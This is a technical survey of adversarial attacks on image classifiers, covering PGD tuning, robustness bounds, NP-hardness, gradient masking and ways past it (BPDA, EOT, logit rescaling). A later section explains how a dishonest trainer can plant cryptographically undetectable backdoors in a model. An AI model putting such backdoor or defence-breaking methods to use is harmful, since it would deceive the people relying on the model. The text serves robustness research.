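Computing fifty times as many gradients as the 40-step run lowered the measured accuracy by 3.9 points. No two rows use the same amount of computation, so the table doesn't show whether extra steps or extra restarts make better use of a fixed amount. Gowal and colleagues consider that trade-off unclear in general. They suggest tuning the other settings with a single run, then using the remaining computation for restarts. A practical advantage of restarts is that they can run in parallel, whereas steps must run in sequence.

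### Losses and target classes

PGD can maximise the cross-entropy or minimise the margin directly. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on MNIST, and among those that always succeeded, cross-entropy led to the largest perturbations. With random target classes and pixel values kept valid by a change of variables, the perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 4.35 for cross-entropy and 3.47 for a margin-type loss. They attribute this to the cross-entropy gradient being about a million times smaller near the original image than near the counterexample, so that no single λ could balance the loss against the size of the perturbation throughout the search.

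This explanation doesn't apply to PGD, which has no λ and whose sign step ignores the size of the gradient unless rounding turns it into zero. Accordingly, Gowal and colleagues found that the two losses performed about equally well in PGD on most networks, with the margin loss slightly ahead in some cases.

Targeting every wrong class in turn multiplies the computation by 9 on CIFAR-10 and by 999 on ImageNet, but it can find counterexamples that an untargeted search, which accepts any wrong label, misses. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has one feature and three classes. Moving the feature in one direction eventually produces a wrong label. Moving it in the other direction also lowers the margin, because another class's score gets closer to the original class's score, but it never exceeds that score within the box. An untargeted run that starts on this second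 side moves to the end of the box and stops there without finding a counterexample. Two untargeted runs from random starts succeed 75% of the time, while one run for each wrong class always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues call the second approach MultiTargeted. It uses each restart to target a different wrong class and, to save computation, can try only the few with the highest scores. Its guarantee covers linear classifiers but not deep networks, for which they could build examples favouring either approach. On the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues' public challenge, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 88.36%, while ordinary PGD with carefully tuned settings lowered it to 88.21%.

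Projected gradient descent usually takes sign steps of about ε/10 on the cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues found these settings reasonable but not the best on any network they tested. They prefer to start with the margin loss and Adam, an optimiser that adapts each pixel's step to its past gradients. Their initial step size is 0.1, which they divide by ten after half of the steps and again after three quarters. They warn that these values also need tuning for each network.

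### PGD as a universal first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard attack by treating attack and training as two parts of one problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label of x, and S for the allowed changes. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training, which adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when the attack finds an exact maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for ReLU networks under PGD, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments to show that the training works.

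PGD may stop short of the true inner maximum, so the value of the whole approach depends on how close it comes.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times on the same images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both normally trained networks and networks trained against PGD. In one experiment, they recorded the loss along 20 runs from random points around an image. The loss rose similarly in each run and soon levelled off. In another, they started 100,000 runs around each of five images. The final losses formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower on the networks trained against PGD.

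The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the loss had many separate peaks of nearly equal height.

From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. If so, PGD would be a "universal" first-order adversary, and a network that resists it should resist all such attacks. They added that isolated peaks with a much higher loss might still exist.

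If none of 100,000 random starts reaches a much higher loss, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points around that image lead to a peak that high. The experiment doesn't limit how high the undiscovered peaks are. The box around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and it can easily contain a region of counterexamples that fewer than 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to.

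For networks trained against PGD, the conjecture has held up fairly well. Gowal and colleagues lowered the accuracy of the two challenge networks to about 88.2% on MNIST and 44.0% on CIFAR-10, from 89.3% and 45.8% under the best PGD attacks in the original paper. The original attacks had therefore missed counterexamples, but finding them lowered measured accuracy by less than two percentage points on either network.

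The clustering doesn't occur on every kind of network. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, examined two cheap training methods. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of different images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. They ran PGD 10,000 times on single images with a network trained by clean logit pairing. On some images the final losses varied widely, and only well-placed starts exceeded log 10, the level above which a ten-class network must give a wrong label. They also measured accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images with ε = 0.3 and increasingly strong versions of PGD:

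| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, 1 run | 200 steps of about 0.2, 1 run | 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Training against PGD | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses the settings of Mądry and colleagues. Under these settings logit squeezing looks moderately robust, but it offers almost no protection against the strongest attack. The second column changes both the size and the number of steps, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to either alone. The last column changes only the number of runs, and accuracy falls from 39.0% to 5.0%. When Doldo and colleagues tested seven adversarially trained CIFAR networks, restarts gained at most about 0.3 points. The agreement between runs that Mądry and colleagues observed therefore depends on the network and has to be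 checked again for each new training method.

### What the path of an attack adds

Accuracy under attack measures only whether each search succeeded. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asked whether the path PGD takes reveals more about robustness. Durgule trained three models with the same small convolutional design on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing: one on clean images, one on a mix of clean and PGD images with ε = 0.1, and one on a similar mix with ε = 0.2. Durgule then attacked 3,000 correctly classified images per model with 20 steps of PGD from one random start, and recorded the loss, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and whether the label had changed at every step. A separate test with three restarts measured accuracy on the full test set.

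The model trained on clean images scored 0% in that test. The other two scored 72.98% and 75.26% at ε = 0.1, but 8.35% and 68.24% at ε = 0.2. Their average loss along the path was still similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that the loss curve doesn't reliably indicate robustness, because models with similar curves differed by about 60 points in accuracy.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the loss curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1, where the two models' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points. The gap of 60 points appears at ε = 0.2. One would expect similar curves from models that are about equally robust at the ε of the attack. The result for gradient direction is more informative, because it shows that a steady gradient direction is a poor guide to how robust a model is. At the first step with ε = 0.1, the average cosine similarity was 0.758 for one model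 and 0.198 for the other, although they were almost equally accurate under that attack.

The models differed most clearly in the number of steps before the label changed. The model trained on clean images usually failed after the first step. The ε = 0.1 model's failures were spread over the run, and the ε = 0.2 model still classified many images correctly at the end. The accuracy figure already gives the share of images classified correctly after all 20 steps, but the path also shows when the failures occurred. If many labels change in the last few steps, a longer run would probably find more counterexamples.

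Durgule judged 20 steps sufficient because the average loss had levelled off by then. But the loss can still be rising on individual images when the average is level, and the study did not check for such images with AutoAttack or another stronger attack.

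## What a found counterexample proves and what a failed attack leaves open

One counterexample refutes a claim of local robustness, because the claim covers every input in the perturbation set. Even if the attack found it by luck or has a bug in its gradient calculation, the classifier still gives that input a different label.

A failed attack has checked only a few of the points in the perturbation set. PGD with 100 steps and 20 runs checks about 2,000 images. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to 17 levels, so the set contains up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different 8-bit images. The gradients steer the attack towards promising images, but there could still be a counterexample among the rest. The attack is therefore a one-sided search that can prove a counterexample exists but can't prove that there are none.

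The same logic applies in formal explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues call a set of fixed features sufficient if it guarantees the label for every allowed input. If a counterexample differs from the original input in only one feature, any set that omits this feature fails to guarantee the label, so the feature is necessary. A failed attack doesn't show that an explanation can safely leave a feature out.

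### Accuracy under attack as an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have no counterexample. Accuracy under attack is the share that the classifier labels correctly and for which the attack finds no counterexample. It counts all the robustly classified inputs, plus any vulnerable inputs that the attack missed, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the tightness of this bound depends on the strength of the attack.

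*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack but still calls the result an upper bound, because someone may discover a stronger attack.

Counting an image as vulnerable when any of several attacks succeeds can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels every clean image correctly, and two attacks each find counterexamples for 40% of the images. Each attack alone gives a bound of 60%. If they succeed on entirely different images, together they give a bound of 20%.

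Different attacks can give very different upper bounds on a network's robust accuracy. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared its own attack with a PGD variant called PGD-100k, using Euclidean perturbations. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the two bounds differed by more than 22 percentage points. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a published CIFAR-10 defence that kept 73.5% accuracy under 25-step PGD with ε = 8/255 and 39.0% under AutoAttack. A network trained against PGD with the same ε kept 29.5% and 27.5%, respectively. Someone who ran only PGD could not have told which of these two networks had the loose bound.

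The bound also applies only to the images tested. With 1,000 randomly chosen images and an accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is about plus or minus 3 percentage points, so the sample's accuracy under attack can be lower than the robust accuracy on all images of that kind.

Some papers report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. *RobustBlack* uses it because robust accuracy also depends on how accurate the classifier was before the attack. If the classifier labels every clean image correctly, the success rate and accuracy under attack add up to 100%, so an upper bound on robust accuracy is equivalent to a lower bound on the share of vulnerable images.

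### Checking a reported counterexample

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the attack's successes are genuine counterexamples. An attack that leaves the perturbation set can make a robust classifier look vulnerable, and the reported accuracy may be lower than the true robust accuracy.

Rounding is one way this can happen, because attacks compute with fractional pixel values and 8-bit images store whole levels. The linear classifier from the section on FGSM has 784 weights of ±0.01 and a margin of 0.5 at the original image. With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves each pixel by 25.5 levels. Rounding this to 26 would put the image outside the perturbation set, so a valid 8-bit image can move each pixel by at most 25. The margin then falls by 0.769 instead of 0.784, to −0.269, so the rounded image is still a counterexample. If the margin before rounding had been −0.01, the same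 rounding would have made it positive and restored the original label. The safe order is therefore to round each pixel towards its original value, confirm that the image is within ε, and then run the classifier.

A counterexample applies to the deployed classifier only if that classifier makes the same error. Attacks often run on a research copy that takes an array of numbers, whereas the deployed program may read a file, resize the picture and use a compressed network with rounded weights. These differences can turn a small negative margin on the copy into a positive one on the deployed version. Saving the perturbed image and running it through the whole deployed program shows whether the error remains. An image that fools only the copy disproves only the copy's local robustness. When a program adds random noise to its input, a single changed label proves little, so the robustness claim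 has to be about something stable, such as the label the program gives most often.

A counterexample counts as a mistake only if the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, unlike in the earlier case of a 3 redrawn as an 8. People can check this by labelling the perturbed images without seeing the originals. For data other than images, the chosen perturbation set may include inputs whose true class is different. If it lets a loan applicant's income vary by half, for example, it probably includes applicants who should get a different decision.

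### From a failed attack to a claim of robustness

The inference from "the attack failed" to "the classifier is robust here" needs several premises:

1. The attack ran on the function that the claim is about.
2. The search could reach the whole perturbation set.
3. The search finds a counterexample whenever there is one within its reach.
4. The search found no counterexample.

The four premises together imply that no counterexample exists, but the attack's output directly shows only the last one.

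If the research copy differs from the deployed classifier, an attack on the copy can miss real counterexamples as well as produce the false ones described above. For example, the deployed program may round its weights in a way that creates a counterexample the copy doesn't have.

A mistake with units can keep the search from covering the whole set of allowed perturbations. If a program expects pixel values between 0 and 255 and someone gives it ε = 0.03, it changes each pixel by at most 0.03 of one level, and nearly every classifier will pass that test. Too few steps or too small a step size can also leave parts of the set out of reach. FGSM reaches only one point of the set, so the premise that the search can reach the whole set is always false for FGSM.

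Both of these premises can be checked. Someone can compare the attacked function with the deployed one on the same files and work out how far a pixel can move. The claim that the search finds every existing counterexample is much harder to support. It is true of FGSM on a two-class linear classifier, where a failed attack proves that no counterexample exists, but it is false in general for PGD on a neural network. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) treats an attack such as PGD as an imperfect oracle, which may miss misclassified perturbations that exist. Its guarantees in that setting limit how often the given attack succeeds against a learning algorithm, but not how many vulnerable inputs remain.

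### A classifier with a flat margin

A small example shows how badly the search can fail even when the function and the settings are right. Suppose a two-class classifier has n features and the margin

m(x) = 0.2 − max(0, min(xᵢ) − 0.5)

where min(xᵢ) is the smallest feature value. ReLUs can compute this, because min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b). The original input is 0 in every feature and ε = 1, so each xᵢ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The margin is 0.2 at the original input and stays at 0.2 until every feature exceeds 0.5. It becomes negative once every feature exceeds 0.7, and it reaches its minimum of −0.3 at (1, …, 1).

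Because the gradient at the original input is zero, FGSM returns that input unchanged, and PGD started there never moves. If the other class has a constant score, changing the loss doesn't help, because any loss computed from the two scores is flat wherever both scores are flat.

With one feature, random starts solve the problem quickly. A start above 0.5 is on the slope, from which small steps lead to a counterexample. A quarter of the interval from −1 to 1 lies above 0.5, so one restart succeeds with probability 0.25. Ten restarts all fail with probability 0.75¹⁰, about 0.056.

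With 20 features, the start has to exceed 0.5 in all of them, which has a probability of 0.25²⁰, or about 9 in 10¹³. If even one feature starts below 0.5, the gradient is zero and the search can't move. An attack that made a thousand random restarts per second would need about 35 years on average to find its first counterexample.

The counterexamples are the points with every xᵢ above 0.7, so anyone who reads the formula can write one down. An attack that tried the corner (1, …, 1) would succeed with a single run of the classifier. The problem is hard for PGD because PGD uses only the slope at the points it visits, and the slope is zero almost everywhere in the box.

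### What failed restarts measure

Random restarts provide a statistical guarantee only about the attack's hit rate p, the probability that one restart with the given settings finds a counterexample for the given image. If the restarts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p = 3/n, that probability is about e⁻³, or 5%, so n failures in a row rule out hit rates above roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. The previous section's bound for the 100,000 runs by Mądry and colleagues came from this rule.

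For small n, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives 26% after ten failures. The true hit rate in the one-feature example is 25%, so it would still be just under the limit after ten failures in a row. In the 20-feature example, a million failures would correctly show that the hit rate is below 3 in a million, but not whether it is zero or 9 in 10¹³. The classifier can be robust only if the hit rate is zero, and even that isn't proof, because an attack can miss an existing counterexample from every starting point.

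The guarantee also requires every restart to use the same image and settings. One failed restart on each of 1,000 images doesn't limit the hit rate on any single image to 3 in 1,000, since the rate may be zero on most images and high on a few. A different step size or loss gives a different hit rate, which the earlier runs did not measure.

A low hit rate gives little reassurance against an attacker, who chooses the perturbation rather than drawing it at random. A single rare counterexample is enough for an attack to succeed. It also disproves a formal explanation, which holds only if no allowed change alters the label.

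### When failure is evidence

A failed attack does not prove that an image has no counterexample, but it can lower the probability that one exists. Suppose an attack succeeds on a share d of vulnerable images, meaning those that have a counterexample. If every success passes the checks above, the attack never succeeds on a robust image. By Bayes' rule, a failure then multiplies the odds that the image is vulnerable by 1 − d.

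Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images correctly and half of them are vulnerable. An attack that finds counterexamples for 90% of the vulnerable images succeeds on 450 and fails on 550, of which 50 are vulnerable. A failed attack therefore lowers the probability that an image is vulnerable from 50% to 9%. An attack that finds counterexamples for only 10% succeeds on 50 and fails on 950, of which 450 are vulnerable, so a failure lowers the probability only to 47%. Accuracy under this weaker attack would be 95%, although true robust accuracy is 50%.

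The starting probability matters just as much:

| Probability of a counterexample before the attack | After failure, attack detects 10% | After failure, attack detects 50% | After failure, attack detects 90% | After failure, attack detects 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 91% | 50% |

For an undefended image classifier, the bottom row is the realistic one, since researchers have found counterexamples for nearly every image they tried at the usual values of ε. If an attack fails on such a network, a faulty attack is a better explanation than robustness. The failure is stronger evidence of robustness if the network was trained against strong attacks and other attacks have also failed on it.

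The attack's code alone isn't enough to determine d. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that an attack's strength depends on the defence it faces. An attack may detect 99% of the vulnerable images for one network and almost none for another, so a rate measured on the first can't be assumed for the second. The paper proposes planting a known counterexample in a modified copy of the classifier and checking whether the attack finds it. Without such a check, as Gomes observes, a researcher who suspects that a network's gradients are misleading may be unable to confirm it, because the right attack may still be unknown.

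Repeating a failed attack also provides less evidence of robustness than the first failure did. If an attack that detects 90% of vulnerable images has failed, running it again doesn't reduce the 9% chance that the image is vulnerable to 1%. The attack is bad at detecting the vulnerable images it missed, so a second run may miss nearly all of them again. An attack that works differently is more informative, and the relevant d is the share it detects of the vulnerable images that the first attack missed.

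### NP-hardness

There is strong theoretical evidence that no fast attack can find a counterexample whenever one exists, for every network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered ReLU networks together with linear conditions on their inputs and outputs, and asked whether some allowed input leads to an output that meets the conditions. Finding a counterexample is a question of this form. They argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast general algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

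The argument encodes logic puzzles as networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause has at least one true part. Katz and colleagues use one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute each clause with a ReLU. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired a gap in this proof. Inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the part of the construction meant to force them close to 0 or 1 accepted every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with an expression that is zero only when the input is exactly 0 or 1.

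They also showed that the problem stays hard for a network with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables, the network computes

y(x) = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − tⱼ)

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. The quantity tⱼ adds up the three parts of clause j, counting xᵢ for a variable and 1 − xᵢ for its negation. With every input between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum is then zero only if every clause has a true part. So y can reach n/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

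A small change turns this into a question about local robustness. Let the margin be m(x) = n/2 − ½ − y(x), take the point with every xᵢ = ½ as the original input, and set ε = ½, so the perturbation set is the whole box. At the original input, y is zero, so the margin is positive if the formula has at least two variables. If the puzzle has a solution, that solution has margin −½ and is therefore a counterexample. If it has no solution, and each clause contains three different variables, the margin is at least ½ throughout the box, because moving inputs away from 0 and 1 can reduce the penalty for a failed clause but lowers the first sum by at least as much. An attack that always found existing counterexamples would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

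PGD is a fast algorithm as long as the number of steps and restarts doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network. If it satisfied the third premise for all ReLU networks, it would solve NP-complete problems efficiently, which almost no computer scientist believes is possible. The same is true of any other fast attack, including future ones.

NP-hardness also suggests that robustness is harder to verify than a counterexample. A counterexample is short and takes one forward pass to check. If every true claim of local robustness had a similarly short and checkable proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most theorists also doubt. Some robust classifiers do have short proofs, but probably not all do.

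These results describe the worst case. A network trained on photographs may be much easier to verify than one built from a logic puzzle. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, developed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because an algorithm can then try every on-off pattern. But the problem remains hard even in simple networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number).

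### Counterexamples that no efficient search can find

NP-hardness leaves open whether anyone could produce a specific classifier whose counterexamples are infeasible to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how a dishonest trainer could do this if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank hires a company to train its loan classifier, and the company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision for any applicant by slightly altering the application.

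A simple version uses a checksum. The trainer divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret pattern of n bits. If the signs of the coordinates in every group match the pattern, the network replaces its normal output with the label that one chosen coordinate specifies. For any given input, a random pattern matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so with n around 2,000 ordinary testing would never trigger the backdoor. But changing the signs of at most n + 1 coordinates is always enough to trigger it and select the label. As in the flat-margin example, the counterexamples are extremely rare, but anyone who reads the network can construct them easily because the pattern is stored in it.

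Goldwasser and colleagues then replace the checksum with a digital signature, which uses a secret key to sign messages and a public key to check signatures. The backdoored network contains only the public key. It treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, and its output differs from the original network's only if the signature is valid. Someone with the secret key can sign any message, and so can alter any input to get the desired label. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two networks differ amounts to forging a signature, even for someone who can see every weight. Full access to the gradients therefore doesn't help.

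The assumption behind this construction is that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on it. The conclusion has several limits:

- It covers efficient searches, meaning those whose running time grows polynomially. An exhaustive search would still find the counterexamples.
- The original network must itself have no counterexamples in the same perturbation set. If it has some, an attack may find those, and the backdoor only adds others that are harder to find.
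- The basic version works on inputs made of zeros and ones and changes at most n + 1 of them, where n is the length of the signature. Each change may be as large as 1, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a small maximum-norm box around a photograph.
- Someone who inspects the network may notice that it contains a signature check, even though they can't trigger it.

A second construction removes the last of these limits for networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features, in which training adjusts only the output weights. The dishonest trainer follows the training algorithm exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data. Yet every input to the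 backdoored network has a nearby counterexample. If honest networks of this kind were robust, no efficient attack could reliably find these counterexamples, because its success would distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one. Anyone who sees one backdoored input next to its original can find them, however, because the difference between the two is the key and works on every other input.

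Neither construction is evidence that ordinary training produces counterexamples of this sort. When an attack on an honestly trained network fails, misleading gradients are a far more likely reason. But the constructions do show that a classifier can withstand every practical attack and still not be robust.

A counterexample that is too hard to find may not matter if the attacker has limited computing power and no key. Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier work by Garg and colleagues on classifiers that are robust only in this weaker, computational sense. The bank in the example can't rely on such robustness, because the company that trained its classifier has the key. The difficulty of the search also doesn't protect a formal explanation. Any claim that a set of features guarantees the label is false if a counterexample exists, even if nobody has found it.

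## Why attacks fail on classifiers that are not robust

A gradient attack can fail on an image because the image has no counterexample, because the attack's settings are poor, or because the classifier's gradients don't lead to the counterexamples that exist. Only the last is gradient masking, which depends on the classifier, the perturbation set, the loss and the starting points.

The flat-margin classifier in the previous section is an example of gradient masking, but the one-feature classifier on which PGD stayed between 0.25 and 0.5 is not. Its gradient pointed towards the counterexamples, and PGD missed them only because the step size was wrong.

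According to Gomes, real robustness moves the decision boundary, where the label changes, further from the image, while masking leaves the boundary close by and changes the direction of the gradient. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction from CIFAR-10 images. The loss rose quickly and stayed high on an undefended network, and rose much less on a defended network without masking. On masked networks, it rose sharply very close to the image and then fell, so a single large step overshot the peak.

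A network can also be robust on some images and masked on others, so evidence of masking doesn't mean all its measured robustness is false.

### The 2018 case study

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The papers claimed that these defences could withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but gave no proofs. Seven of the defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which are gradients masked by the design of the defence. (Networks trained with FGSM can learn to mask their gradients without any such design.) Athalye and colleagues' attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits the original papers had set.

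| Defence and dataset | Obstacle to the gradient | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Step without a useful derivative | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, ImageNet | Steps without a useful derivative, some also random | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, CIFAR-10 | Nearest-neighbour search | – | 5% |
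| Stochastic activation pruning, CIFAR-10 | Randomness | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Long computation | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, MNIST | Long computation | over 95% | 55% |

These figures are for each defence without added adversarial training. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a statistic for detecting attacked images and was not proposed as a defence.

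The other two defences were the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below the claimed level. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

### Steps without a useful derivative

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. Athalye and colleagues call gradients that are missing or wrong "shattered".

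The designers of thermometer encoding built a special attack against it. An adversarially trained version of the defence kept 80% accuracy under this attack. Adversarial images built on a different network, without any access to the defence, lowered accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access could also use those images, so the special attack must have been weak.

Athalye and colleagues solve this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real classifier on the forward pass but, on the backward pass, replaces the step that lacks a usable derivative with a similar function that has one. For thermometer encoding, the substitute's entries rise gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Against thermometer encoding alone, BPDA cut accuracy to 1% at ε = 0.015. The adversarially trained version, which had trained only against the weak attack, fell from 80% to 30% at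 ε = 0.031, well below the 47% of PGD training without the encoding.

Suppose the linear classifier with 784 weights of ±0.01 now rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before scoring the image. Each pixel of the image is already a multiple of 0.1 strictly between 0 and 1, and the margin is 0.5. The true gradient is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. If the backward pass ignores the rounding, the substitute gradient is that of the classifier without rounding. An FGSM step of 0.1 then moves every pixel to a neighbouring tenth, which rounding does not change, and the margin falls to −0.284.

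If ε were 0.04, rounding would undo every allowed change, and the classifier would be robust at this image. The true gradient is zero in both cases, so we can't use a zero gradient to tell masking from robustness.

The attack uses the substitute only to choose a direction, so a poor substitute can make the attack fail but can't produce a false counterexample. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on the forward pass as well made the attack useless against one defence and many times weaker against another.

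### Scores too large for the arithmetic

Rounding inside the computer can also mask gradients. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy as

(p_c − 1) · ∇s(x, c) + Σ over i ≠ c of pᵢ · ∇s(x, i)

where pᵢ is the confidence in class i and ∇s(x, i) is the gradient of its score. As p_c approaches 1, all the coefficients approach zero.

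Suppose the linear two-class classifier from the earlier example, without the pixel rounding, has a margin of 1.1 on an image. FGSM with ε = 0.25 lowers the margin by 1.96, to −0.86, and finds a counterexample. Multiplying both scores by 100 at every input changes no labels, so the counterexample remains, but the margin at the original image rises to 110.

The confidence in the other class is therefore about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in single precision, a common 32-bit format, is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this confidence as zero. It also stores p_c as exactly 1. Both coefficients are then zero, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and FGSM returns the original image.

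The computed gradient is already wrong at much smaller gaps. Single precision rounds p_c to 1 once the gap reaches about 17, which makes the first term zero if the program computes p_c − 1 by subtraction. The other terms stay nonzero until the gap is about 104. Between those values, the attack follows a gradient that raises the other classes' scores but has no term for the score of c.

The margin loss doesn't have this problem because it contains no exponentials. Its gradient is the difference between two score gradients, so in the rescaled example every entry is +1 or −1, and FGSM finds the counterexample. Dividing the scores by 100 before computing the cross-entropy works too. Double precision only raises the gap at which the problem occurs to about 745.

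Croce and Hein found this failure in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective, but dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective. They also compared losses on 43 networks. Under the version of PGD that was most often the strongest, average accuracy was 54.84% with the cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Gowal and colleagues had found little difference between the two losses on most networks, so a few networks with severe failures may account for much of this gap.

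Another solution, from *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), is to rescale the scores at every step by dividing them all by the current gap between the top two and multiplying them by a constant t. With two classes, the size of the gradient is then proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which is largest at about t = 1.28. An earlier version of the method used t = 1, chosen by experiment, which gives 97% of that maximum. Yu and colleagues report that their loss produces stronger attacks than the cross-entropy and margin losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

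Networks can produce large logits without being designed to. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) examined networks that store values as single bits and found one whose logits were about four times larger than those of comparable networks. These large logits saturated the softmax, so FGSM failed more often. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) found vanishing gradients in networks that use low-precision numbers. Rescaling the logits, which does not change the predicted labels, gave the paper's attacks a near-perfect success rate.

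Low precision can also shatter gradients, because the derivative of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that this gives a false sense of security in heavily compressed models, and suggests building the attack on a full-precision copy. The effect occurs only when the network rounds the values it computes from its input. If only the stored weights are rounded, the output still changes gradually with the input, and the gradient remains usable.

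### Randomness at test time

Some defences randomly change the image or the network on every run. Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen units, and random resizing and padding alters the image before classification. Each gradient is therefore computed for one random version of the classifier, while the next run uses another. This is easy to detect because the gradient at the same point differs from run to run.

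The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over several random versions before each step. This works because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. Averaging k independent gradients reduces the noise by a factor of √k and multiplies the computation by k.

Ten samples per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which its designers had tested only with a one-step attack. The designers of random resizing and padding had attacked a small, fixed collection of random patterns and called an attack on a larger collection "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead averaged over the whole distribution of patterns, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. In that test they counted an image as a success only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten trials, which reduces the risk of counting an image that fools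 the classifier only under some random patterns.

### Long chains of computation

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN clean the image in many sequential steps before classifying it. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all these steps. If each of 1,000 steps shrinks the gradient to 0.9 of its size, the final gradient is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ of the original, which single precision rounds to zero. If each step enlarges it by a factor of 1.1, the final gradient is more than 10⁴¹ times the original, beyond the largest number single precision can store.

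PixelDefend uses a model of what CIFAR-10 images usually look like to move the input towards a more probable image. Its designers considered computing an attack through the whole process impractical, partly because the gradients vanish. Athalye and colleagues avoided those gradients with BPDA and reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

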